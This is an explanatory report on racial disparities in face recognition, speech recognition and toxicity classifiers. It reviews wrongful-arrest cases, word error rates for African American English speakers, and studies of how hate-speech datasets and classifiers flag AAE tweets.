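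Blurred images can lead to wrongful arrests even though blur made strangers less likely to match in the experiment. The experiment used a fixed threshold, so the software could return no match. In many police investigations there is no threshold, and the software always returns a list of, say, the 50 most similar people. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. If the culprit is in the database but the image is too blurred, the list may still consist entirely of other people.

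Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in an algorithm's false match rates do not matter when a search returns a fixed number of candidates, because the list is the same length whoever is in the photograph. But race can still affect who appears on the list. A database with more Black faces is more likely to contain a convincing lookalike for a Black suspect, and an algorithm that is poor at telling Black faces apart may rank the wrong person first.

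### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft from a shop about a year earlier. A security camera had recorded the thief, but the video was poor and a shadow obscured the thief's face. Face recognition software had matched an image from the video to a photograph of Williams.

The police had no witness to the theft. They showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The employee was repeating the software's comparison of a photograph with a poor image, so the choice only looked like independent confirmation. Officers didn't check Williams' alibi. He had been driving home from work at the time, according to a news report carried by Techyes.

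Police handcuffed Williams and put him in a car as his daughters watched, then held him for 30 hours. The prosecutor's office later apologised and said he could have the case expunged from his record. Detroit's police chief called the investigation "sloppy, sloppy". The city paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database.

The software made the first error, but this case doesn't show whether it would have done better with an equally poor image of a white thief. Either way, the police could have prevented the arrest by checking where Williams had been.

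### How many wrongful arrests are known

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (2026), Yu and Wessler of the ACLU list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. They write that most of the known cases involved Black people. At least three of the 14 were white, including Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

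News reports and the AI Incident Database add three names that are not on the ACLU's list:

- Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in 2024 over alleged check fraud
- Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who lost his job, his home and custody of two children after his arrest, as Oladeji (2026) reports in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*
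- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)

This brings the total to at least 17 named people by November 2026, at least eight of them Black. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes another man, under the name "Nick", whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested.

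An earlier count that Cuellar and colleagues cite had seven cases, six of them involving Black people. The Black share has fallen as more cases have come to light, but it is still far above the Black share of the US population, about 12 percent. The share of cases doesn't measure the algorithms' bias, because it also depends on how often police search for Black suspects and how many Black people are in the databases. The total is also incomplete. Police often don't tell defendants they used face recognition, and in Kimberlee Williams' case they concealed it from the court that issued the warrant, according to Yu and Wessler.

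### What police do with a match

In at least seven of the ACLU's cases, a witness chose the wrong person from a line-up after the software had suggested that person. The software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's, so its candidate is likely to look more like the suspect than the others in the line-up do. A witness who picks the closest likeness will then seem to confirm the match.

Police also overlooked strong contrary evidence. In Detroit, they arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect in the video was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

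Asking an officer to check the software's match is a weak safeguard. Images that are difficult for the software tend to be difficult for people too, and people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Evidence from outside the photograph, such as a phone's location or a work record, is a better check because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

The false match rate matters more directly when software issues alerts automatically. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Because of false alerts, staff followed or expelled some customers and searched others, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false match rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from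 using the technology in its stores for five years. They also blamed poor images and a lack of staff training. The choice of neighbourhoods would have exposed more Black customers to false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

Under the settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has enacted a similar rule. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reports. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police department's policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads. New York's police had the same rule when they arrested Trevis Williams.

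## Speech recognition: dialect, recording quality and a gap that persists

Speech recognition software turns speech into text for voice commands, video captions or dictated medical notes. As with a face match, anyone can check whether the result is correct. Finding out why errors are more common for Black speakers is harder, because the recordings researchers compare were often made in different places and decades, with different microphones.

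A traditional speech recogniser has two main parts. The acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits a possible sequence of words, and the language model estimates how likely people are to say that sequence at all. For a recording A, the software chooses the word sequence W with the largest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

Suppose someone says "he a pastor", leaving out "is". If the sound fits "he a pastor" three times as well as "he's a pastor", but the language model gives "he's a pastor" ten times the probability, the software writes "he's a pastor". Unfamiliar pronunciation causes errors in matching sounds to words, and unfamiliar grammar causes errors in estimating which words are likely. Many newer systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, do both in one neural network, which makes the two sources of error harder to separate.

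### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural, almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, both in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length.

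The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's made the most, with 0.45 and 0.23. Very bad transcripts, with error rates above 0.5, were even more unequally distributed, making up 23 percent of the Black speakers' snippets but only 1.6 percent of the white speakers'.

### Pronunciation or grammar

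Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the systems' vocabularies, and found that they did not. In both groups, 98 to 99 percent of the words spoken appeared somewhere in each system's transcripts.

The companies keep their language models secret, so the researchers tested three public ones, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words the model treats as reasonable continuations at each point. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. AAE grammar made individual phrases harder to predict, but it was rare in the interviews. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". In a sample of 150 snippets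 from Black speakers, the average snippet had 47 words, 3.5 AAE features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar.

The researchers then found 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word, such as "and my mother was a".

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
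| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

When Black and white speakers said identical words, the error rates averaged 19 percent for Black speakers and 10 percent for white speakers. The ratio is about the same as for the full snippets, though the gap is smaller than the 16 percentage points found there. Differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain errors on identical words. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were worse at handling Black speakers' pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, probably because the companies had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers.

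However, the test included only phrases that a white speaker had also said, which excludes most phrases with AAE grammar. It shows that a large gap exists without AAE grammar, but it doesn't rule out that AAE grammar also causes errors. It also can't separate the effect of pronunciation from that of recording quality, because a poor recording makes even identical words harder to recognise.

### Differences among Black speakers

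The average error rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, a wider gap than between white men (0.21) and white women (0.17). Error rates also varied by place, though the rate in Rochester was almost as low as in Sacramento.

To explain this pattern, a linguist counted AAE features in 50 snippets from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived. The number of features divided by the number of words is called dialect density. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The sentence has 13 words and five features, including a dropped "t" in "at" and the verb form "done changed", so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38.

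| Place | Speakers | Average dialect density | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento | 17 white | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | not measured | 15% |

Error rates rose with dialect density, and men's snippets had a higher density than women's (0.13 compared with 0.096), so dialect, or something correlated with it, is part of the cause. The gender pattern may not hold for other recordings. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four American dialects, including AAE, in which women who spoke minority dialects had the highest error rates.

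### Cassette tapes and missing microphones

Recording quality can vary along with dialect. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which combines projects that used different recording equipment. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) ran Whisper on seven sets of interviews from the corpus and compared its errors with how the interviewers had made the recordings.

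| Interviews | Equipment | Error rate on full interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Tape | 33% |
| Lower East Side, New York | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 27% |
| Washington, DC, 1960s | Tape | 22% |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21% |
| Washington, DC, 2010s | Digital | 20% |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19% |
| Rochester | Digital | 14% |

The three sets recorded on the weakest equipment had the highest error rates, although the older Washington tapes were only slightly worse than the digital recordings from Atlanta.

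A documentary about Princeville allowed a more direct test, because its makers had interviewed residents much as the linguists had, but with professional equipment. Li and colleagues ran Whisper on single utterances and found error rates of 56 percent on the Princeville tapes and 29 percent on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film. The film's rate was close to the 25 to 27 percent for the two sets from Georgia. People from the same town should speak similar dialects, so recording quality probably accounts for much of the difference between the tapes and the film. Speaking style could account for some of it, since people may speak more carefully for a film crew and editors may prefer clear speech.

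Princeville also had the most distinctive language. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each place, and most of these models predicted the Princeville transcripts least accurately. Princeville had the highest dialect density in the 2020 study and was the only place with tape recordings. That study's trend line for errors and dialect density pools all three places, so the tape recordings, rather than dialect, could explain part of the slope.

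The original finding largely stands, although the size of the gap is less certain. Only 21 of the 73 Black speakers lived in Princeville. Interviewers recorded the Washington speakers digitally in 2016, yet the median error rate there was 31 percent, well above the 15 and 18 percent in California. Human transcribers marked unintelligible speech in 16 percent of the Black speakers' snippets and 11 percent of the white speakers', so the Black speakers' audio may have been somewhat worse overall. But Koenecke and colleagues got nearly identical results when they removed snippets with questionable content. The tape recordings probably inflated the overall gap between error rates of 35 and 19 percent, but Li and colleagues' results can't establish by how much because their data included no white speakers.

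Region is another confounder, since all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that rural Humboldt County and urban Sacramento had similar error rates. This is some evidence that regional accent matters less than dialect, but only within California.

### Habitual "be"

Comparing different words spoken by the same people reduces the effect of recording quality, because each person's words usually come from the same microphone. Martin and Tang did this in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), using the word "be" in CORAAL. They found 376 uses of habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30", and 2,974 other uses, as in "they might be in the house". They tested Google's commercial system and the open-source DeepSpeech.

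| System and audio | Other "be" correct | Habitual "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, single utterance | 72% | 33% |
| Google, whole speaking turn | 77% | 29% |
| DeepSpeech, single utterance | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSpeech, whole speaking turn | 49% | 15% |

Longer audio raised Google's accuracy on ordinary "be" but slightly lowered it on habitual "be". A language model trained on mainstream American English could cause this, because more context makes it more likely to replace an unfamiliar construction with a familiar one. The software might turn "I be in my office by 7:30" into "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which changes the meaning from a habit to a plan.

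Speech recognition was still less accurate on habitual "be" after Martin and Tang accounted for the speaker, the speed of speech, background noise and errors on the surrounding words. Noise had no consistent effect of its own. This is compatible with the results from the Princeville film, because Martin and Tang's noise measure may not capture other recording faults, such as tape distortion.

Pronunciation can explain a gap between speakers who say the same words, but grammar adds errors in phrases that a comparison of identical phrases leaves out. The finding therefore also corrects the conclusion that many readers drew from that comparison.

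### Dropped consonants and the missing copula

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of individual features, using 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. The pronunciation feature was the dropping of a final consonant after another consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", which is common in AAE but also occurs in other varieties of English. The grammatical feature was the null copula, as in "she happy" for "she is happy".

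They ran five open systems. Two were versions of Kaldi, a traditional system with separate acoustic and language models, one trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. Two were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which converts sound to letters and ran without a language model. The fifth was the smallest English version of Whisper. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds that the software writes a word exactly right when the speaker pronounces the final consonant, divided by the odds when the speaker drops it. A ratio of 1 would mean that dropping the consonant made no difference.

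| System | Overall error rate | Odds ratio for a dropped consonant | Points added by a null copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 9.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 13.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 11.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 13.0 |
| Whisper, smallest | 28.5% | 1.23 | 11.7 |

A dropped consonant mainly affected recognition of the word it belonged to. It raised the error rate of the whole utterance by at most about three points, and this effect disappeared in four of the five systems when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once. A null copula raised the utterance's error rate by 10 to 14 points in all five systems.

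Mojarad and Tang expected that the features might compound, since one wrong word can lead the software to misread the next. In simplified form, their model for an utterance is

error rate = baseline + a × (dropped consonant) + b × (null copula) + c × (both)

Here a and b are the separate effects of the two features, and c is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of a and b. A positive c would mean that the features compound. The estimates of c were all slightly negative, between −1 and −3 points, and none differed significantly from zero. The effects therefore appear to add up, though the margins of error allow for a combined effect up to eight points smaller or four points larger than the sum.

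Larger models and more training data lowered the overall error rate but did not reliably reduce either effect. Dropped consonants had a smaller effect on the word itself in the larger wav2vec model than in the base model, but a larger effect on the whole utterance. The null copula raised the error rate by more points in the larger version of both model families. These are only two comparisons, and neither involves a recent system. Mojarad and Tang did not test larger versions of Whisper or any recogniser built on a large language model.

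Scoring rules may also affect the results. CORAAL's transcripts use standard spelling however a word is pronounced, so a system that writes "tes" when a speaker drops the final "t" of "test" makes an error. But the transcripts omit the copula when the speaker does, so a system that restores the standard form by adding it makes an error. In an eight-word utterance, inserting one "is" would raise the error rate by 12.5 points, about as much as the measured effect. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the software wrote where the copula was missing, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from harmless insertions and how much from errors in the surrounding words.

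Recording quality could also account for some of the null copula effect, if people in badly recorded interviews left out the copula more often. The statistical model gave each speaker a separate baseline but did not include the place of recording. Dropped consonants were hard to identify. Two human annotators agreed on only 60 percent of them, and errors in those labels would tend to make the measured effect of dropped consonants too small.

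### Tests with the same equipment for both groups

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided differences in both region and recording conditions. It tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest. The speakers all read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today", so grammar could not differ either.

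| System | African American speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% |
| Google | 26% | 16% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% |
| Average | 20% | 15% |

The average gap was five points, but IBM's system had no gap. Average error rates were higher for Mexican American speakers (23 percent) and Yakama speakers (21 percent) than for African American speakers. The test included only four people from each group, so one speaker with an unusual voice could change the result considerably.

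Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels, but the two vowel patterns they counted can explain only a small part of it. Some of the African American speakers pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently, or "pin" and "pen" alike, and the software made mistakes on these vowels more often. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on African American speakers, 10 of which coincided with the two patterns, and 1,218 errors on white speakers, 6 of which did.

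*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and home-care patients in New York City. Each patient wore the same type of wireless microphone. All four systems were less accurate for Black patients. Even the most accurate, Amazon's general-purpose system, had a median error rate of 39 percent. The study recorded 35 Black and white patients, but the 860 transcribed utterances came from five Black and five white patients. The researchers chose long recordings with little background noise, so noise probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences in age, illness or individual speech are harder to rule out with ten people.

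Such errors could affect treatment, because the researchers want to use transcripts to identify patients at risk. The transcripts of Black patients' speech were also less accurate for words about emotions and social relationships, so a program that checks for signs of depression or isolation would have worse information about Black patients, even if it processed every transcript the same way.

Neither study is large enough to estimate the gap for the whole population, but the gap appeared in both without the differences in recording equipment that complicate CORAAL.

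### Do stronger language models help?

The newest recognisers pass sound to a large language model already trained on text. AAE is scarce in that text, so the language model might push unusual speech towards mainstream wording. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested this on about 26,000 recordings from Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences. They compared one system without a language model, three versions of Whisper (which learns its language model from transcripts) and five systems built on large language models.

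| System | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No language model* | | | | |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| *Language model learned from transcripts* | | | | |
| Whisper, small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper, medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper, large | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| *Large language model* | | | | |
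| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite, 2B | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite, 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups in all nine systems. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant in every system except the largest Whisper model.

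Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models do not amplify racial bias. They base this on the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, and the lowest rate often belonged to Asian speakers. By that measure, the larger Granite model was fairer than every version of Whisper. When Black speakers are compared only with white speakers, the largest Whisper model instead has the smallest ratio, at 1.1, and the Qwen models have the largest, at 3.0 and 3.7.

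The larger Qwen model made fewer errors on Black speakers than any other system, so Whisper's smaller ratio doesn't make it the better choice for Black users. Qwen's ratio is high because it made very few errors on white speakers, and Whisper's rates are close together partly because it made more than three times as many. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the language model, because the systems also differ in their training data and in how they process sound.

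Fair-Speech is a limited test of dialect because it records speakers' ethnicity but not whether they speak AAE, and people reading a set sentence have no occasion to use habitual "be" or leave out a copula. The recordings come from mobile devices, which could differ between groups. However, background noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech, the larger Qwen model's overall error rate rose from 4.7 to 7.4 percent, an increase about half as large as the gap between Black and white speakers on the original recordings.

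### Has the gap narrowed over time?

Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2020, but researchers have not repeated the original test on the same Black and white speakers with each new generation of software. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. For each dataset, it measured the gap in error rates between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the highest error rate. The gap narrowed significantly in only two.

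Most of the accents belonged to people who speak English as a second language, such as Vietnamese and Korean speakers, and none of the datasets covered AAE. The study therefore does not measure the gap for African Americans, but it does describe how such a gap could persist. Developers had reported 61 evaluations of these systems on English speech, and only 12 used datasets designed to include different accents. If a new version gets worse on a dialect that nobody tests, its developers may release it without noticing.

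### Training on African American speech

An obvious remedy is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on speech from the group it transcribes poorly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on part of CORAAL and tested it on other utterances from the same corpus. The average error rate fell from 34.4 to 27.2 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. They did not test either version on white speakers, so we cannot tell how much of the racial gap this closed.

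The improvement also did not carry over to the documentary film, where fine-tuning raised Whisper's error rate on the Princeville residents from 29 to 82 percent, even though the training data included interviews from the same town. The model may have adapted to the corpus's recordings or transcription style more than to the dialect. The original test would not have revealed this, because Li and colleagues split the corpus by utterance, so the same speakers and recordings could appear in both the training and test data.

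The experiment does not rule out that training on more AAE speech would help. Li and colleagues froze Whisper's encoder, the part that processes sound, and retrained only the part that turns the result into text. If most of the errors come from processing the sound, as the identical phrases suggested, their method left the main problem largely untouched. A better test would retrain the whole network on AAE speech from many places and microphones, then measure errors on new Black and white speakers recorded in the same way.

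## Toxicity classifiers that flag African American English

Websites use toxicity classifiers to choose which comments to hide, delete or send to a human moderator. Whether a post is abusive can depend on who wrote it, who it was written to, and what the words mean in the writer's dialect. The labels used to train and test these classifiers are opinions, usually those of paid annotators who see only the text.

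### From labelled posts to a score

Abuse is rare, so researchers usually search for examples. The Davidson dataset (2017) consists of tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Of the 24,783 tweets, 77 percent were labelled offensive. The Founta dataset (2018) combines a random sample with negative tweets that contain Hatebase terms. Five crowdworkers labelled each of its roughly 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

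A simple classifier learns a weight w for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a post:

log odds of abuse = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and each x is 1 if the post contains that word and 0 if it doesn't.

"Finna" is an AAE word for "about to" and has nothing to do with abuse. But suppose that among otherwise similar posts, annotators labelled 90 percent of those with "finna" abusive and 60 percent of those without it. The odds of an abusive label are then 9 to 1 with the word and 1.5 to 1 without it, so a model trained on these labels learns that "finna" multiplies the odds by six. A harmless post that would get a 10 percent probability of abuse without "finna" gets 40 percent with it.

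Annotators can skew labels when they misread AAE. Many African Americans use the n-word with a final "-a" as a friendly term, and "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave the AAE sentence a score of 95 percent and its mainstream equivalent 6 percent.

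Even if every label is correct, the way posts are collected can bias a classifier against African American English (AAE). When posts are found by searching for offensive words, most of the AAE posts collected contain those words, so the training data includes little harmless AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) note in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that the Davidson dataset has disproportionately many AAE tweets because some of the search terms are common in AAE.

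### How researchers find AAE in tweets

Twitter doesn't record its users' race or dialect, so most of this research relies on an automatic dialect detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million tweets with location data from 2013 and, for each user, averaged the racial make-up of the small census areas the tweets came from. Their model learned four vocabularies, one for each demographic group, by assuming that people mostly use words typical of their neighbourhood. For any tweet, it estimates how much of the language comes from each vocabulary. Researchers call a tweet "white-aligned" if most of it comes from the white vocabulary.

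The detector recognizes African American English (AAE). Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, and 30 were associated with the African American vocabulary. Habitual "be" before a verb was 12 times as common in tweets by users with high African American scores as in tweets by white-aligned users.

However, the detector considers words one at a time. "She at home" contains only ordinary words, so the detector can't recognise it as AAE. It relies partly on respelled swear words, which could exaggerate the link between AAE and offensiveness. It also gives no score to a message that contains none of the words it knows, as *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) points out.

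### How often classifiers flag AAE

Sap and colleagues ran the detector on both datasets. Tweets with more AAE were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta dataset (0.35). The correlations were much weaker for the most serious labels, "hate speech" (−0.06) and "hateful" (0.14).

They then trained a neural network on each dataset. The Davidson model wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46 percent of AAE tweets without that label, compared with 9 percent of white-aligned tweets. Annotators may have labelled some of these tweets hate speech. The Founta model wrongly predicted "abusive" for 26 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned ones. Among tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it classified 30.5 percent of the white-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2 percent of those in AAE.

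Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The Davidson model classified about 94 percent of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 88 percent of white-aligned ones. It could reach 94 percent despite so many false positives only because at least 88 percent of the AAE tweets in the test were labeled "offensive".

Davidson and colleagues trained simpler classifiers on five datasets and applied them to 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by white-aligned users. The table shows the main results.

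| Training data | Predicted label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

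Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated the second dataset, but the classifier still flagged AAE tweets for sexism twice as often. Racism was the exception to the general pattern, as the two Waseem classifiers rarely predicted it for either group.

Errors in the dialect detector can't account for all of this. Sap and colleagues also tested their models on tweets by 374 African American and 3,184 white people who had reported their own race. The Davidson model gave the African Americans' tweets an average probability of 20 percent of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for white people's. The ratio of about 1.5 is smaller than the 2.1 between AAE and white-aligned tweets, as one would expect if many African Americans don't tweet in AAE.

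### Telling annotators about the dialect

To test whether annotators misjudge AAE because they lack context, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Some workers saw only the text, while others also saw the tweet's likely dialect or a note that the author was probably Black. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
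|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of "offensive to anyone", but only the author's likely race significantly reduced "offensive to you".

The workers received both a dialect label and instructions stating that the n-word with "-a" and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the dialect from that of following instructions. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white.

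*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Explaining the dialect to annotators may correct a misunderstanding without changing these attitudes. If a dataset's creators don't record who the annotators were, nobody can check how much their attitudes affected the labels. Davidson and colleagues note that 48 percent of the Founta dataset's annotators were in Venezuela, and that its creators didn't consider whether this affected the results.

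### Profanity, subject matter and grammar

More frequent swearing may explain some of the gap in flag rates between AAE and white-aligned tweets, but two of the swear words, the n-word with "-a" and "bitch", account for little of it. In Davidson and colleagues' study, the first appeared in 2.25 percent of AAE tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, and the second in 1.7 and 0.5 percent. The Davidson classifier flagged 22 percent of AAE tweets and 8 percent of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would account for only about 3 of the 14 percentage points between the groups.

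Davidson and colleagues also compared AAE and white-aligned tweets that contained the same word, and concluded that the disparities tended to persist. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the Davidson classifier flagged about 99 percent of tweets with the n-word in both groups. The groups differed mainly in which label the classifier gave them. It labeled more of the white-aligned tweets "hate speech" (64.5 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for AAE) and more of the AAE tweets "offensive". The classifiers trained on the Waseem datasets still flagged more of the AAE tweets with the n-word as sexist.

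Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested a wider range of swear words. They trained two newer language models on the Davidson and Founta datasets and applied them to 50,000 AAE tweets. In about 6,000 of these tweets, they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning. The table shows the share of tweets that each model flagged as hateful, offensive or abusive.

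| Tweets | Davidson model | Founta model |
|---|---|---|
| All AAE tweets | 29% | 25% |
| Tweets with swear words | 99% | 96% |
| The same tweets after replacement | 66% | 57% |

Swear words clearly have a large effect, but most of the reworded tweets were still flagged. In a check of 50 tweets, 22 percent of the replacements had left a swear word or changed the meaning. If that rate holds for all the reworded tweets, and the Davidson model flagged every faulty one, it still flagged about 56 percent of the properly reworded ones. Those tweets may have been hostile in other ways, or the model may have reacted to other words. Harris and colleagues didn't reword any white-aligned tweets, so their experiment can't show how much of the racial gap comes from swearing. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, reproduced the effect but found that its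 size depended heavily on the choice of replacement words.

Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammar, including habitual "be" and double negatives. The Davidson model labelled 25 to 29 percent of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28 percent of all the AAE tweets. But the detector had selected all of these tweets for their AAE vocabulary, so the result shows only that grammar adds little in posts that already contain such words. It doesn't show how a classifier would treat a post whose only AAE feature is its grammar.

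Subject matter could also differ between the groups. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in the Founta dataset were associated with both AAE and labels of abuse. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tested six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Even after controls for grammar, types of words and meaning, most tools scored AAE less favourably in most settings. Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

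None of these studies has an agreed standard for which AAE posts are actually abusive. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that without reliable labels for both abuse and race, they can't rule out real differences between their two groups of tweets.

### Correcting the labels or the model

One remedy is to change how the model learns. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to keep information about AAE out of a classifier's internal representations. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE and barely affected hate speech detection overall.

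Other results favour correcting the data. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested several automatic methods and, according to Harris and colleagues, found that common techniques reduce bias against AAE less than correcting the training data does. Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests one way to get better labels, but they didn't train a classifier on them.

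As with the X-ray models, flawed labels also distort tests of whether a correction works. A model that correctly stops flagging harmless AAE will seem less accurate if researchers score it against the old labels.

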